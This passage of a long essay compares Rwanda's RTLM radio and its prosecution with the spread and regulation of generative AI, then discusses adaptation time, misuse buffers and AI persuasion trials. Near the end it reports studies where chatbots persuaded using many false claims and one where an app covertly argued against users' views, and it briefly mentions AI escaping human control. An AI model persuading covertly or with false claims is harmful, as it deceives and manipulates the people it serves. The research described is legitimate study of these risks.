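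Danning then tested whether reception helped to predict violence. He repeatedly fitted the model to three quarters of the villages and used it to rank the rest. In a random pair of villages, the model ranked the one with more participants higher 64.4 percent of the time with the reception data and 64.5 percent of the time without it. He concluded that either something was wrong with the measure or the broadcasts had not increased participation.

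Danning's point about listening habits is good, but it doesn't account for the original result. If signal strength was a poor measure of listening but the errors were random, they would usually hide an effect rather than create one. Errors could create a false effect only if they followed some pattern connected to violence. Danning suggests that the shape of the land may have produced such a pattern by influencing where people built their houses, but he doesn't show that this happened. His prediction test is also weak. A typical difference in reception changed participation by about 12 percent, and villages differed for many larger reasons, so removing reception would barely change the rankings even if its effect were real.

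The best-supported conclusion is that RTLM, mainly through its influence on the militias, somewhat enlarged a genocide that others had organised. This limits what jamming could have achieved. Yanagizawa-Drott's 51,000 is the estimated difference between having RTLM and not having it, and he notes that other propagandists might have filled the gap. The public campaign for jamming began on 3 May, when most of the killing was over. Closing the station in February, when Rucogoza complained for the second time, would probably have done more than jamming.

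### The media trial and the appeal

The UN Security Council set up a criminal tribunal for Rwanda in November 1994. It tried Nahimana and Barayagwiza together with Hassan Ngeze, who edited the extremist newspaper *Kangura*. After a trial of more than three years, the judges convicted all three on 3 December 2003 of genocide, conspiracy, incitement to genocide, and persecution and extermination as crimes against humanity. They told Nahimana that "without a firearm, machete or any physical weapon" he had caused thousands of deaths. Straus notes that no other international court had punished people for this kind of media incitement since Nuremberg, where judges convicted Julius Streicher, the publisher of *Der Stürmer*.

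The appeal judges overturned much of the verdict on 28 November 2007.

| Defendant | 2003 sentence | 2007 sentence | Convictions that survived the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahimana | Life | 30 years | Incitement to genocide and persecution, for RTLM broadcasts after 6 April 1994 |
| Barayagwiza | 35 years | 32 years | Genocide, extermination and persecution, for his part in organising violence through his party |
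| Ngeze | Life | 35 years | Incitement in *Kangura*, and aiding genocide and extermination in his home region |

The judges overturned the conspiracy convictions because the evidence did not rule out that the men had pursued similar aims without a joint plan. They also overturned Nahimana's genocide conviction, but still held him responsible as a superior who had failed to stop or punish his staff. They thought he still had control over the station during the genocide, partly because he had intervened to stop its attacks on the UN peacekeepers. They no longer held Barayagwiza responsible for what RTLM aired.

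The judges also ruled that RTLM's broadcasts between January and 6 April 1994 had stirred up ethnic hatred, but that prosecutors had not proved they were direct calls for genocide. The tribunal had no jurisdiction over crimes committed before 1994. As a result, no conviction that survived appeal was based on RTLM's first nine months of broadcasts, when closing the station would have done the most good. A criminal ban on inciting genocide applies late by design, to avoid punishing speech that is merely hateful. Rucogoza's agreement with the station covered hateful broadcasts from the start, but he had no way to enforce it.

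Inciting genocide is a crime even if nobody acts on it, so the case did not depend on the dispute over RTLM's effect on the violence. Straus stresses that his findings do not excuse the broadcasters.

The first judgment came ten years and five months after RTLM's first broadcast, and the appeal judgment four years after that. The case against Kabuga over the station's financing took longer. At the House hearing in May 1994, Des Forges had named him as RTLM's owner, and the Rwandan ambassador had conceded that Kabuga "probably" held shares. The tribunal indicted Kabuga in the 1990s, but French police did not find him until May 2020, when he was living near Paris under a false name. His trial in The Hague opened in September 2022, with charges that included incitement through RTLM. In 2023 the judges found him unfit to stand trial because of dementia and suspended the case indefinitely.

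### Rwandan media law since the genocide

The RPF has governed Rwanda since it won the war. For years afterwards Radio Rwanda was the country's only station, and private stations did not return until 2004. A 2001 law punished "sectarianism", meaning speech or acts that divide people, and a 2008 law created the crime of "genocide ideology", with prison terms of 10 to 25 years. Its definition was broad enough to include mocking someone or laughing at their misfortune, if this was part of dehumanising a group.

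Amnesty International argued in 2010 that these vague laws frightened journalists and opposition politicians out of legitimate criticism. In 2011 a court sentenced the newspaper editor Agnès Uwimana Nkusi to 17 years over articles critical of the government. The Supreme Court cut her sentence to four years in 2012 and cleared her of genocide ideology and divisionism. Parliament narrowed the definition of genocide ideology in 2013 and replaced the law in 2018. The state regulator suspended the BBC's broadcasts in the Rwandan language in October 2014, after a BBC documentary questioned the official account of the genocide.

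In its defence, the government argues correctly that Rwanda has better reason than most countries to fear hateful broadcasts. But RTLM's 1993 agreement already included a rule against dehumanising speech, which the station ignored because powerful people protected it. Harsher penalties would not have changed that, and a government can use them against journalists who have no such protection.

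## How fast AI has spread and how far its regulation has come

RTLM won listeners quickly partly because many Rwandan households already owned a radio. AI chatbots had the same advantage on a larger scale. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, an American with a phone or computer could use it that day for free, whereas a family in the 1920s had to get a receiver before it could hear KDKA. This helps explain why generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) spread so quickly, and it complicates any comparison with broadcasting.

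### Radio, television and AI on one scale

*Selected Communications Media* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2003) lists the share of American households with a radio or a television set. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives the results of a quarterly online survey of working-age Americans.

| Technology | What the figure counts | Penetration |
|---|---|---|
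| Radio | US households with a set | 39% in 1930, 73% in 1940, 91% in 1950 |
| Television | US households with a set | 9% in 1950, 64.5% in 1955, 87.1% in 1960 |
| Generative AI | US adults aged 18 to 64 who say they use it | 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024, 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026 |

Radio was in 39 percent of homes ten years after KDKA's election broadcast. Television was in 44.7 percent of homes in January 1953, more than eleven years after full commercial service began, or about seven excluding the war years. When Bick, Blandin and Deming first surveyed AI use in August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT's release, 44.6 percent of working-age adults said they used generative AI (*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, 2025).

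AI's lead over television comes from those first 21 months. In the next 21 months, AI use rose by 17 percentage points, or just under 10 a year. Television gained about 11 points a year between 1950 and 1955, even though families had to pay for the sets and the FCC refused new stations for half of that time. Growth in AI use isn't slowing yet, though. The rise of 3.9 points in the second quarter of 2026 was the largest since the survey began.

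*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the academic study based on the same survey, found that AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, counting from the first mass-market product in each case.

The radio figures are the least certain. The Census Bureau's older historical tables list 28.5 million families with radios in 1940, which would be roughly 82 percent of the country's about 35 million households instead of 73 percent.

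### What counts as using AI

A household figure records a purchase that served everyone in the home, while the AI survey counts individuals. The share of households with at least one AI user would probably be higher than 61.8 percent. But the survey may also count people who have barely used AI. Bick and colleagues ask people with jobs whether they use generative AI for work and whether they use it elsewhere, and they count anyone who says yes to either question as a user. Someone who asked a free chatbot one question last winter might say yes, whereas a family that had paid for a radio presumably listened to it.

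According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), nearly 90 percent of people who use AI tools do so every week, but only a quarter do so every day. Applied to the 61.8 percent of working-age adults who say they use them, these shares imply that about 55 percent of working-age adults use AI tools weekly and about 15 percent use them daily.

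Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found more daily use in *Americans and AI 2026*, a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults of all ages. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them daily, including 4 percent who used them almost constantly. The survey should have found less daily use than one of working-age adults, because about three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use chatbots. Differences in wording may explain the conflict, but the safest estimate is that between 15 and 25 percent of Americans use AI every day.

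Roughly seven in ten non-users also told Gottfried and colleagues that they were unlikely to start using chatbots within a year. If these non-users are right, at most about two-thirds of American adults will be using chatbots in early 2027.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimated that 31.3 percent of Americans aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 17.8 percent of people that age worldwide. Instead of surveying people, Microsoft starts with usage data sent back by Windows devices, more than a billion of them according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). It then adjusts for other devices, internet access and population.

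凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's September update, puts the share of working-age people using AI in the second quarter at 33.0 percent in the United States and 18.8 percent worldwide. The share averaged 28.8 percent in the richer countries Microsoft calls the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South. That gap has widened from 9.8 points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6.

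| Measure of American use | People covered | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use, Bick and colleagues | Ages 18 to 64 | Second quarter of 2026 | 61.8% |
| Weekly use, calculated from Stanford's figure | Ages 18 to 64 | Second quarter of 2026 | about 55% |
| Chatbot use, Gottfried and colleagues | All adults | February 2026 | about 50% |
| Use estimated by Microsoft | Ages 15 to 64 | Second quarter of 2026 | 33.0% |

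Microsoft's American figure is barely half the survey figure for the same quarter. The survey may overstate use, since people may exaggerate and an online survey may attract those who are comfortable with new software. But Microsoft sees only part of people's AI use and has to estimate the rest, such as chatbot use on iPhones and Macs. That matters more in the United States than in most countries because so many Americans own Apple devices. Microsoft ranks the country 21st, just behind Hungary and Taiwan, which suggests its method misses many American users. Its estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are also weak, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

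Microsoft's figures are still the best available for comparing countries. For the United States, 33 percent is a reasonable low estimate of regular use and 55 percent a reasonable high one.

### Firms and their workers

Businesses report much lower use than individuals. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that 17 to 20 percent of American firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. A government working paper that TechInformed summarised puts the share at just over 21 percent in the second quarter.

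These percentages count each firm once, regardless of its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also weights firms by the number of people they employ, which raises the share using AI from 18 to 32 percent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18 percent of firms had adopted AI and about 41 percent of workers used generative AI in their jobs, while a survey of senior managers implied that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted some form of AI.

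Changes over time are also hard to measure. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from whether firms used AI to produce goods or services to whether they used it in any business function, so part of the increase since then comes from the new wording. Use at work hasn't risen steadily. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, report that 33.3 percent of employed adults used it in the third quarter of 2024, 31.0 percent in the next quarter and 32.7 percent in early 2025, before the rate climbed to about 41 percent in November 2025.

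In late 2024, economists estimated that AI assisted between 1 and 7 percent of all American working hours and saved its users time equal to 1.4 percent of total hours. These figures are probably out of date, because coding tools have improved a great deal since then, but they show that many people can use AI without relying on it for much of their work.

### The EU AI Act, from draft to enforcement

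The European Commission proposed an EU law on AI in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and are used to run chatbots. The US Congress had similarly written its 1912 radio law for ships, before broadcasting took off. But the EU was still negotiating its law when ChatGPT came out, so it could add rules for general-purpose models before passing it.

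The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but most of it applies in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates.

| Date | What starts | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act is in force, with no duties yet | 1 year 8 months |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses | 2 years 2 months |
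| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 years 8 months |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement, and duties to label deepfakes and tell people they are talking to a chatbot | 3 years 8 months |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | 4 years |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems (originally August 2026) | 5 years |
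| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) | 5 years 8 months |

For a year, companies such as OpenAI had duties under the EU's AI Act that the European Commission could not enforce. The Commission gained the power to investigate them, order changes and impose fines only in August 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI.

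The European Commission can demand access to a model for testing, fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. However, the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says its AI Office will keep relying on "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its powers where these are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the research group Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

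The rules for high-risk systems haven't started. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, with the new date depending on whether technical standards were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the signing of the amendment to 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to begin. The law firm Cooley notes that the amendment also added new prohibitions.

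Providers of older models also get more time. Under the original timetable, those with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*.

European regulators could already act against chatbots under an older privacy law. On 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release and 16 months before the AI Act came into force, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it changed its privacy notices and added controls. The case supports Kreps's argument that existing statutes and agencies do much of the early regulating, although privacy law gave the authority no power over most of the dangers the AI Act covers.

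### American state laws and the missing federal statute

Four years after ChatGPT's release, the United States has no general federal AI law. Bullis (2026) counted dozens of bills in the two chambers in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Eleven had cleared committee by mid-September, but the full House had not yet taken up any of them, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals for the most advanced models. Each would create a new regulator, and all three were still pending on 4 December.

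Congress has passed a law against one narrow harm. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Few people were willing to defend publishing such images, just as few had been willing to defend rigged quiz shows.

Presidents have acted without Congress, and their rules have been easy to undo. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. By December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues, the Trump administration was in effect requiring approval before companies released advanced models. The White House had also given the developers of those models until 31 December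 to hire outside safety auditors.

This resembles Hoover's position before the *Zenith* ruling, when most broadcasters followed rules he had little power to impose. The administration may have a stronger legal basis than Hoover did, but no court has yet settled how far it can go without a statute. A later president could also drop the arrangement.

Several states have passed their own AI laws. California's, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, but its legislators postponed it in August 2025, before it took effect.

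Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI, as they tried to stop cities from regulating radio interference in the 1920s. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress may be moving the other way, since Hashim and colleagues found that all three pending proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

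### China and South Korea

China regulated chatbots faster than the EU or the United States. Seven government agencies issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, which took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. Companies offering generative AI services to the Chinese public must keep their output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content.

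The agencies could move this quickly because they did not need a legislative vote and China already controlled what people could publish online. Weimar Germany also had early rules for radio, which made a later takeover easier. China still has no general statute on AI by the definition used for radio, although its legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026.

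South Korea's National Assembly passed a framework law on AI in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and to manage risks from "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. Microsoft estimates that 37.1 percent of working-age South Koreans used generative AI in the quarter when the law took effect, up from 30.7 percent in the second half of 2025.

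### Years and users when the law arrived

An estimated fifth of American homes had a radio when Congress passed the Radio Act in 1927. The Census Bureau's percentages for radio start in 1930, so this estimate divides the Hoover Presidential Library's count of just over six million sets in early 1927 by roughly 28 million households.

| Technology and place | First general statute in force | Time since arrival | Penetration at that date |
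|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, US | February 1927 | 6 years 4 months | About 20% of households |
| Television, US | February 1927, through the radio law | 14 years before commercial service began in 1941 | None |
| AI, EU | August 2024 | 1 year 8 months | No comparable figure. A year or so later, 28% (Italy) to 44% (France) of people aged 15 to 64 in the five largest countries |
| AI, South Korea | January 2026 | 3 years 2 months | 37% of people aged 15 to 64 |
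| AI, US | None by December 2026 | 4 years so far | 62% of adults aged 18 to 64 by survey, 33% of people aged 15 to 64 by telemetry |

Congress has until March 2029 to regulate AI as quickly as it regulated radio with the Radio Act, if speed is measured in years. Measured by users, it is already late, because even Microsoft's low estimate of AI use is well above the share of American households with a radio in 1927. Comparing people with households is unlikely to change that result. Each radio household contained several listeners, so adjusting for this would bring the two figures closer, but only about a fifth of Americans lived in such homes.

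The EU's lead over US radio regulation is smaller if measured to the date when officials could first enforce the law. The Federal Radio Commission refused to renew 83 licences in July 1927, five months after Coolidge signed the Radio Act. The European Commission had to wait two years for its main powers over general-purpose AI models. By then, Microsoft estimated AI use at close to 50 percent in France and Ireland.

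The United States adopted rules on particular harms from television only after most homes had a set. The share of homes with one was 87.1 percent in the year Congress banned rigged quiz shows, 95.5 percent when the ban on cigarette commercials took effect, and 98.2 percent when the Children's Television Act passed. The EU's AI Act could follow a similar pattern. Employers in the EU can already use AI to screen job applicants, but the rules written for that use in 2021 will not bind anyone until December 2027.

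## Whether AI's speed leaves time to adapt

About a fifth of American homes had a radio when Congress passed the Radio Act. AI use had passed that level by 2024, and Congress still has no general law for it. People who find this comparison alarming usually rely on four premises:

1. Societies take decades to adapt to a new medium.
2. AI is spreading much faster than that.
3. The harm AI can do grows as more people use it and as it becomes more capable.
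4. Institutions cannot work much faster than they do now.

If all four claims are true, serious harm will arrive before the rules and habits that could contain it. The argument is fairly weak for jobs, where firms have to change first, and stronger for attacks that a few people could carry out with a cheap model.

### How long adaptation has taken

Some broadcasting regulation took less than a decade. Britain took four years to settle who would run its radio, and Congress took just over six. Rules on what American stations could air took up to 29 years, with the longest delays where harm was hard to prove and an industry had money at stake. Smoking followed the same pattern. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note that societies took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its consequences.

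In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) takes a hopeful view of the long run, concluding that new norms and institutions eventually absorbed all seven of the upheavals he examines, from the invention of writing to the internet. But a great deal of harm can occur before institutions adapt. Germany built a broadcasting system that could resist its own government only after a dictatorship and a world war.

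Fears about a new medium can fade because they were mistaken, because people got used to the harm, or because somebody dealt with it. Some sceptics argue that such fears are mostly panics. In 1954, for example, US senators held hearings on whether comic books made children delinquent, which hardly anyone worries about now, but comic-book publishers also adopted a strict code later that year. A record of false alarms is a reason to doubt the next one, but in 1993 it wouldn't have helped anyone judge whether the complaints about the Rwandan radio station RTLM were justified.

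### Trying AI and depending on it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy slowly, as electricity and computers did. Before a new capability affects the economy, they argued, companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. They restated the argument in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them about jobs, because unemployment was below 5 percent and employment was still rising even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable.

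The adoption figures mostly fit this view. Most working-age Americans say they use AI, but at most about a quarter of adults use it every day. But companies are adopting AI faster than they are setting up ways to supervise it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, RAND, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of firms that already use AI. Almost a quarter were making at least moderate use of AI agents, which can act on their own, but only one in five said they had a mature way of governing them.

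AI is also changing faster than radio's basic technology did after 1927. The Federal Radio Commission kept the band where it was, so listeners could go on using their old sets, and regulators could apply what they learned from one case to the next. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often judges find the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

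The index measures what AI can do when given a well-defined project, and firms still have to decide which projects to hand over, so it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. But it does make past adoption a poorer guide to the future, because a company has to redesign much more work around an agent that succeeds in 2.5% of attempts than around one that succeeds in 40%.

Lawmakers can gain time by drafting rules before a product has many users. American television stations needed licences before they had an audience, and the EU proposed its AI law 19 months before ChatGPT came out. But early drafting works only if lawmakers understand what they are regulating. The 1927 radio law could cover television because television stations also needed frequencies, but lawmakers had not anticipated broadcasting when they wrote the 1912 radio law, or general-purpose models when they wrote the first draft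 of the EU's AI law.

### Harm without many users

The number of users does not reliably predict harm. The Rwandan radio station RTLM did much of its damage through militias that recruited people who had not heard it, and German radio hurt or helped the Nazis depending on who controlled it.

Slow adoption of AI by businesses does not slow down attackers, which matters for the normal-technology view. A business may have to reorganise before it can use AI, but someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers does not. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this.

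Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why it is hard to keep AI away from such attackers. The most advanced models cost more and more to train, so only a few companies can make them. But once a model reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024 an estimated 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3. A government that can watch the few companies at the frontier still cannot watch everyone who might obtain an older ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid.

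Kapoor and Narayanan reply that harm also depends on what defenders do with the same tools. For years anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Security teams adopted these programs, often with deeper access to the systems than an attacker would have, and on balance the programs improved security. They concede that the change was painful, and that for a while teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

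People sometimes describe adapting to AI as a race between capability and control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define the gap at time *t* as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences and C_control is society's combined ability to understand, monitor and stop them. The gap widens when capability grows faster than control, but control may still be adequate if the safeguards began with a comfortable margin. A constant gap, on the other hand, may already be unsafe. The two quantities also have no common unit, so the equation can't be used to determine whether time has run out, which depends on the particular harm and the defence against it.

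### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her examples of preparation include helping power and water companies rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She thinks the buffer for AI that helps novices create known pathogens had already begun when she wrote.

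She suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay the release of models that anyone can download and run, so that the buffer ends later. Researchers can also forecast dangerous abilities earlier, for example by testing whether a model helps people with the steps of making a weapon, so that the buffer starts sooner. But she opposes trying to keep a given ability out of circulation permanently, because governments would have to monitor ever smaller computers and ever more people.

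The length of the buffer depends on whether it ends when a capability runs on consumer hardware or when the public can first use it. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, because people can rent access to a strong model or download a slightly weaker one. An attacker with some money therefore has to wait months rather than years.

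Institutions have sometimes acted within months. Congress passed the Radio Act ten months after the *Zenith* ruling, and American broadcasters adopted the code that removed Father Coughlin from the air eight months after he excused the Nazi violence of November 1938. Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT four months after its release. These institutions could act quickly because Congress had bills ready, the broadcasters controlled their own airtime, and the Italian regulator could use an older law. Institutions that start without drafts or powers take much longer.

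Bernardi and colleagues describe the preparation as a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify possible responses and assess those.
3. Carry out the suitable ones and measure how well they work, which leads back to the first step.

They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep this cycle going. A response can work at any of three points, which they call avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, a company may face emails that trick employees into giving away their passwords. To avoid them, it can make staff addresses harder to collect. To defend against them, it can train employees to recognise such emails and limit who has access to sensitive files. If a thief gets in anyway, the company can remedy the harm by reducing the damage, for instance by having planted false documents on its servers.

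Much of the first two steps can happen before anyone demonstrates a capability, but the third usually can't. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find software flaws so that maintainers can fix them before attackers exploit them. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the project's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. The ledger may lag behind actual repairs, but the gap is very large. AI has sped up the search for flaws much more than the repairs.

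Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that the United States government is badly organised for this kind of work. Preparing for AI misuse requires money from Congress and cooperation between agencies, states and private firms, and decades of added procedure have made that hard. A president can restrict a few AI companies without that money or cooperation, so restriction looks attractive even where preparation would do more good. They point to the government's attempt to control encryption software, when it limited exports and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

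Toner doesn't claim that buffers will be enough, and she is not optimistic if several new threats arrive within a few years along with economic and political turmoil. She applies the idea only to people misusing AI, because humanity has long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than itself that might escape its control.

### Countries with less capacity to adapt

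A buffer helps only a country that can use it. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring this ability in three parts. *Vulnerability* covers conditions that expose a society to harm, such as poor public health. *Coping capacity* covers the resources a society can use immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and people who can repair networks. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures, such as security standards and training. Their suggested indicators include income per person, tax revenue as a share of the economy and the impartiality of public services.

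Poorer states will generally do worse on these indicators. A health ministry with little money can't hire many security engineers, and a ministry whose staff answer to powerful families may not act on a warning. Rwanda's information minister could not enforce a rule against RTLM's broadcasts.

When the researchers applied the framework to Australia, they could not tell whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. Even a rich country with good statistics therefore can't easily judge its own readiness.

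A smaller share of people in poorer countries use AI, but that doesn't necessarily give those countries more time to adapt, because an attacker can be anywhere. If a company decides to publish a model because American and European hospitals have strengthened their defences, it also exposes hospitals that haven't.

### AI persuasion, from prediction to trials

Persuasion is the AI harm most like those of broadcasting. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, argued that AI could do great damage through persuasion long before it matched humans in general ability. He expected groups to use persuasive AI on their own members as well as outsiders, making ideologies stronger and harder to leave. One of his precedents was radio's part in the rise of totalitarian governments, though that precedent is weaker than it sounds because German radio worked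 against the Nazis until they were in power. Still, he saw the problem early and had little evidence at the time.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports trials in which 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale. Most of them then chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The AI moved people by 9.4 points in the average version of the test, and a chat with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

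The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point. About 30 percent of the claims made by the most persuasive versions were wrong, compared with 16 percent on average. Extra training made a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. People can already run models of that size on their own computers, which leaves almost no time to adapt before persuasive AI becomes widely available.

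Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them for about eight hours of preparation. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It replied almost instantly and wrote nearly 300 words per reply, against the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

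*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions using their names and email addresses. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The AI versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign, and the effect on signing was strongest among people who already agreed with the cause. Nazi radio similarly increased denunciations of Jews most in towns with a long history of antisemitism.

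According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), researchers in separate trials had chatbots argue for a candidate before the 2024 American election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The chatbots had more effect on people who opposed the candidate than on supporters. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

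### What paid conversations do not measure

The researchers in these trials paid people to hold a conversation about politics, so they measured what happens once such a conversation begins, but not how often people would start one without payment.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to measure both in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot app and gave 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these participants also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end, much like those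 in the earlier trials.

The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much.

| Trial | What the AI did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One paid chat on a political issue | 9.4 points on a 100-point scale |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, against human experts | One paid chat on a political issue | 12.9 points at first, 1.9 after 5 to 10 months |
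| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, on petitions | One paid chat about a petition | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more people signed |
| Velez and colleagues, open persuasion | One paid chat about basic income | 21 percentage points on a hypothetical vote |
| Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion | Eight weeks of arguments in ordinary use | 1 percentage point on the same vote |

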